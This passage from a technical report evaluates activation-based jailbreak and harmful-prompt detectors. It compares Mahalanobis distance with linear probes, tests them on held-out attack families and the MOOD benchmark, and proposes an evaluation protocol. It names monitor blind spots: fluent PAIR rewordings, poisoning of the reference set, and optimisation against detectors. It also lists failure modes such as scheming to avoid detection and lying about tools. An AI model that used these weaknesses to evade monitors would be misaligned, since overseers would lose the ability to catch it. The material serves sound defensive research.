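The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. On Ministral, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples, had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance (0.829 versus 0.892) but caught more harmful examples at a 5% false alarm rate (69.4% versus 45.8%). On Llama 3, the probes on raw activations and on sparse features both had an AUROC of 0.972, but their detection rates were 74.8% and 90.5%. F1 also depends on the threshold, so a classifier that ranks examples better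 can have a lower F1 because its threshold suits the training data and not the test data.

The Gaussian's average lead over logistic regression comes largely from two of the eight test sets, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat. Averaged over the other six, the Gaussian leads by 0.6 points on Llama and 0.9 on OLMo2, while logistic regression leads by 0.8 on Mistral and 0.5 on Qwen3. But OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat may be the most relevant sets for an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless chat.

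## Jailbreak styles missing from the reference prompts

The comparisons on familiar data mostly used kinds of harmful prompt that the detectors had already seen. Attackers keep finding new kinds. The main argument for a distance score is that it should catch these too, because a large enough shift in the activations in any direction raises the score.

The opposite argument is that distance measures only how unusual a prompt is. A politely worded request for help with a scam could lie well inside the benign Gaussian, and a harmless chat in a language missing from the reference prompts could lie far outside it.

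The argument for distance also applies only to the one-class fit. A class-conditional fit with a shared covariance is linear, so like a probe it ignores changes perpendicular to its direction. It may still beat logistic regression on new attacks if its direction or threshold generalizes better, but it doesn't flag prompts simply for being unusual.

### Fitted on one collection, tested on the others

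Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested how well a class-conditional fit generalizes to other prompt collections. They trained their multi-layer detector on one collection of labelled prompts at a time and scored it on all eight test sets. The training collections included ToxicChat and Aegis, which labels exchanges between people and a chatbot under 13 kinds of risk. The single-layer baselines, trained on the same prompts, were logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

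On Llama, the detector had an average F1 of 82.4 when trained on ToxicChat and 82.0 when trained on Aegis, compared with 74.4 and 74.3 for logistic regression. These averages include test prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. The table leaves that collection out and averages the other seven sets. Its last column shows the score on those seven sets for a detector that flags every prompt.

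| Trained on | Model | Multi-layer Gaussian | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Aegis | Mistral 7B | 79.1 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| Aegis | OLMo2 7B | 81.3 | 74.1 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| Aegis | Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 69.7 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | Mistral 7B | 75.3 | 68.9 | 59.2 | 77.7 |
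| ToxicChat | OLMo2 7B | 84.5 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | Qwen3 8B | 76.7 | 71.4 | 65.0 | 77.7 |

The Gaussian detector beat logistic regression by 4.2 to 8.9 points. With WildGuardMix as the training set, it led by 1.7 to 4.1 points, so its advantage was larger when the training data were less suitable. Across the eight rows, it won 54 of the 56 comparisons on individual test sets, tied one and lost one.

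When trained on ToxicChat, the Gaussian detector scored worse on Mistral and Qwen3 than a detector that flags every prompt, and logistic regression did so on three of the four models. The threshold is probably at least part of the cause, because only 13% of ToxicChat's test prompts are harmful and a detector trained on similar data learns to flag rarely. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, the Llama detector caught 148 of 239 prompts when trained on ToxicChat and 237 when trained on WildGuardMix.

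XGBoost sometimes did much better than the Gaussian detector on HarmBench. With Mistral and Aegis, XGBoost caught 94% of the prompts, the Gaussian detector 62% and logistic regression 51%. Their F1 scores were 96.98, 76.17 and 67.96. With OLMo2, XGBoost caught 89% and the Gaussian detector 63%.

XGBoost may have achieved this by flagging more prompts, both safe and harmful. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe, the same Mistral version of XGBoost scored 40.83 and the Gaussian detector scored 64.96. F1 at a single threshold doesn't show whether XGBoost separated harmful prompts from safe ones better or only flagged more prompts.

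The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the Gaussian from the effect of using several layers, because only the Gaussian detector combined layers. On Llama with WildGuardMix, about half of its lead over logistic regression came from the extra layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't report results for a single-layer Gaussian trained on Aegis or ToxicChat, so the results in the table can't be split the same way.

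The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of method. On the five test sets that supplied no training data in any of these experiments, logistic regression trained on WildGuardMix beat the Gaussian detector trained on Aegis or ToxicChat on every model, by 3.7 to 10.8 points of average F1. WildGuardMix includes adversarial prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the same researchers made both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, one of the five test sets, so WildJailbreak may resemble WildGuardMix more than a new attack would.

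Training on all three collections gave little further benefit. It changed the Gaussian detector's eight-set average by less than one point on Llama, Mistral and OLMo2, and it reduced the number of HarmBench prompts caught from 237 to 219 on Llama and from 232 to 213 on OLMo2.

### Probes with an attack family held out

A random split of the data hides how badly a detector might do on new attacks. If one jailbreak template supplies 1,000 prompts, a random 80/20 split puts about 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set, so a probe can score well by recognising the template. Leaving a whole collection out of training, as Sim and Park did, prevents this unless another collection contains the same template.

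Holding out a whole kind of attack is a more direct test. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts. That total probably includes the 300 undisguised requests, since 35 times 300 is 10,500. They ran the attempts on five open chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automatic grader decided whether each answer was harmful. They then used a linear probe, a small neural network and a small transformer to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

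When the training and test sets both included all attack methods, probes that averaged the activations of all layers were more than 80% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. Accuracy on the held-out attack often fell below 50%, and the mean was typically under 70%. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. On Ministral, however, accuracy was consistently higher for all three kinds of probe.

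An accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing. The probe has learned features that correlate with successful jailbreaks in the familiar attacks and with failed ones in the new attack. The non-linear probes had the same problem, so a more flexible probe is unlikely to solve it.

The measurements are noisy on models that resist attacks well. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, so the accuracy on any held-out attack depends on a few dozen successes at most.

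These probes also had a different task from a detector of harmful prompts, because every prompt in the study was harmful and the probes had to predict which ones the model would answer. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a probe trained to recognise harmful requests could transfer better than one trained to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. The probe study doesn't test this or include a Gaussian detector, but it does show that good accuracy on a mix of 35 attack methods is weak evidence of good accuracy on a new one.

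### MAAD and its successor

The best direct test of Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar attacks comes from MAAD, a benchmark that covers seven failure modes of chat models. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD. MAAD seems to be an earlier version of MOOD, a benchmark that has the same four authors and also covers seven failure modes. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents the MOOD results.

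Published guard models have already trained on most known attacks, so it is hard to find an attack that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that leave out all seven failure modes. An automatic check flagged 2.9% of samples from this set as matching the description of a jailbreak, but the team attributes most of these matches to errors by the checking model.

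Only one of the seven modes, jailbreaks, consists of harmful prompts in this report's sense. The others concern the assistant's behaviour:

- lying about failed or missing tools;
- using tools without telling the user;
- writing insecure code;
- scheming to avoid detection;
- extreme flattery;
- trying to control the user.

Some prompts in the last three groups are hostile because they come from the same source as the training prompts, but the failure is in the reply.

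For the distance score, Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of the safe training conversations. They added the distance to the guard model's own score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d(x).$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. They used no examples of the seven failure modes to choose $\lambda$.

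The table shows the share of 583 jailbreaks caught at that threshold. The last column shows the results of a different remedy, a guard model that was trained on the original data plus the other six failure modes and uses no distance score.

| Guard model built from | Guard alone | Guard plus distance | Guard with six more failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
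| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 26.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 44.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 54.2% | 63.3% |

The distance score caught between 9 and 22 percentage points more jailbreaks on every model, without training on any jailbreaks. On four of the six models, it did better than using more varied training data. This is the strongest evidence for the main argument, because the distance score found attacks that the guard model, a supervised classifier, missed.

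This result may not fully carry over to a detector on the main model's activations. The detector read whole conversations, including the reply, which a prompt detector doesn't see. The gain also depended on activations from a model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. With activations from the pretrained Gemma 2 9B at the last token, the combination caught 50.0% of jailbreaks, only 3.7 percentage points more than the guard alone. The gain with an ordinary chat model's activations might fall between those two gains, but an operator would have to test it to know.

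Feng and colleagues also report no result for the Mahalanobis distance on its own, so the claim that it was the strongest baseline holds only in a weaker form. In the published averages, which cover eight groups of conversations (the seven failure modes and the familiar unsafe conversations), adding the distance to the guard helped more than any other single addition on five of the six models. On Gemma 2 2B, adding perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, helped more. On Gemma 2 9B, the guard did best with both scores added, averaging 45.7%, compared with 44.8% with only the distance added and 38.8% alone. Over the seven failure modes only, these averages are 39.2%, 38.1% and 31.3%.

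The gain may shrink at stricter thresholds. In an appendix table for Gemma 2 9B, the distance raised the eight-group average from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. These figures need some caution because the table's 43.1% at the 1% rate doesn't match the 44.8% in the main results.

### Strange to a person, ordinary to the detector

Some failures that look very unfamiliar to a person hardly affected the distance. The three groups of conversations about tools and insecure code are quite unlike the ordinary chats in the training set, yet the guard model with the distance score caught at most 8.5% of any group on any model. On Gemma 2 9B, it caught 1.8% of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. If a guard model was trained to recognise rude or dangerous replies,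 its activations may not show whether a database query is secure.

They also plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along two principal components and found that familiar conversations lie close to a line from safe to unsafe. The groups furthest from that line had the largest relative gains from using Mahalanobis distance. But a relative gain can be large because the original detection rate was close to zero. On that model, for example, detection of insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%.

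Harmful prompts in fluent, ordinary language are the clearest evidence for the opposite argument. Derya and Sunar built a detector for Llama 3 8B that computes 15 numbers per prompt, measuring how closely activations at three layers and several token positions align with the direction responsible for refusals. The alarm score is the Mahalanobis distance of those numbers from their values on known prompts. Derya and Sunar calibrated the detector without jailbreaks. It caught every prompt from five of nine standard kinds of attack, but only 58% of those from PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites the request until it reads as natural text. Derya and Sunar explain that the 15 numbers for PAIR prompts are close to those for harmless prompts.

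They also cite evidence that attackers who optimise their prompts against activation detectors, including Mahalanobis detectors, can greatly weaken them.

### Harmless prompts far from the reference set

The distance score that caught more jailbreaks also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a new language. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. At the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone flagged none of the translations, and adding the distance score raised that to 98.4%.

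If Swahili made up 0.5% of otherwise familiar benign traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%. An operator watching that rate could easily miss the change, even though almost every Swahili speaker would trigger an alarm.

The remedy was cheap. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian cut the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and average detection across the eight groups stayed at 44.8%. The earlier formula for a covariance fitted to a mixture of two groups shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the reference set has 50,000 conversations and Swahili lies at a squared distance of 10,000 from their mean. Twenty Swahili examples make up a share $\varepsilon = 0.0004$ of the set, and the squared distance falls to

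$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 0.0004 \times 10{,}000} = 2{,}000.$$

The new examples add a lot of variance along the one direction in which Swahili differs, and the distance divides by that variance.

By the same arithmetic, 20 jailbreaks from one template, accidentally included in a reference set of 50,000 conversations, can keep that template from being flagged almost as well as the Swahili examples did for Swahili. An operator who adds flagged prompts to the reference set to reduce false alarms should therefore read every one first, particularly when several look alike.

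### A test for unfamiliar attacks

None of these experiments settles whether a Gaussian or a probe is better at catching new attacks. The experiments with the multi-layer detector compare different numbers of layers and report F1. Kirch and colleagues tested only probes, and Feng and colleagues tested the distance only together with a guard model. An operator with labelled attacks can run a fairer comparison:

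1. Sort the harmful prompts into families by how they disguise the request, for example encoded text, role-play templates, appended strings and fluent rewordings. Put templates that differ by only a few words in the same family.
2. Hold out one whole family at a time, and hold out the underlying requests too. Otherwise a detector that has seen the same request in another disguise may simply recognise the request. With 300 requests and ten families, fit on 200 requests in nine families, test on the other 100 requests in the tenth, and repeat for each family.
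3. Choose the layer, the shrinkage strength and the probe's penalty on the families that remain in training. Looking at the held-out family during this step defeats the purpose of the test.
4. Collect two sets of benign prompts. One should match ordinary traffic. The other should contain unusual but harmless prompts, such as rare languages, encoded text, role-play, code, and medical or security questions. Include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, to show whether the detector responds to the template or to the request.
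5. Give every method the same layers, the same token position and the same labels. Compare a Gaussian fitted to benign prompts alone, a class-conditional Gaussian, logistic regression, and logistic regression with the benign-only distance added. Only the benign-only fit should ignore the harmful labels. If one method combines several layers, let the others combine them in the same way.
6. Set each threshold on held-out prompts from ordinary traffic, at a false-alarm rate of 1% or, with at least 10,000 such prompts, 0.1%. For a combined score, set the threshold after adding the parts together, so that it has the same allowance of false alarms as the single scores.
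7. Report the detection rate for each held-out family, and the false-alarm rate for each group of unusual benign prompts at the same threshold. With 100 prompts in a family and a detection rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, so treat smaller differences between methods as ties unless they recur across families.
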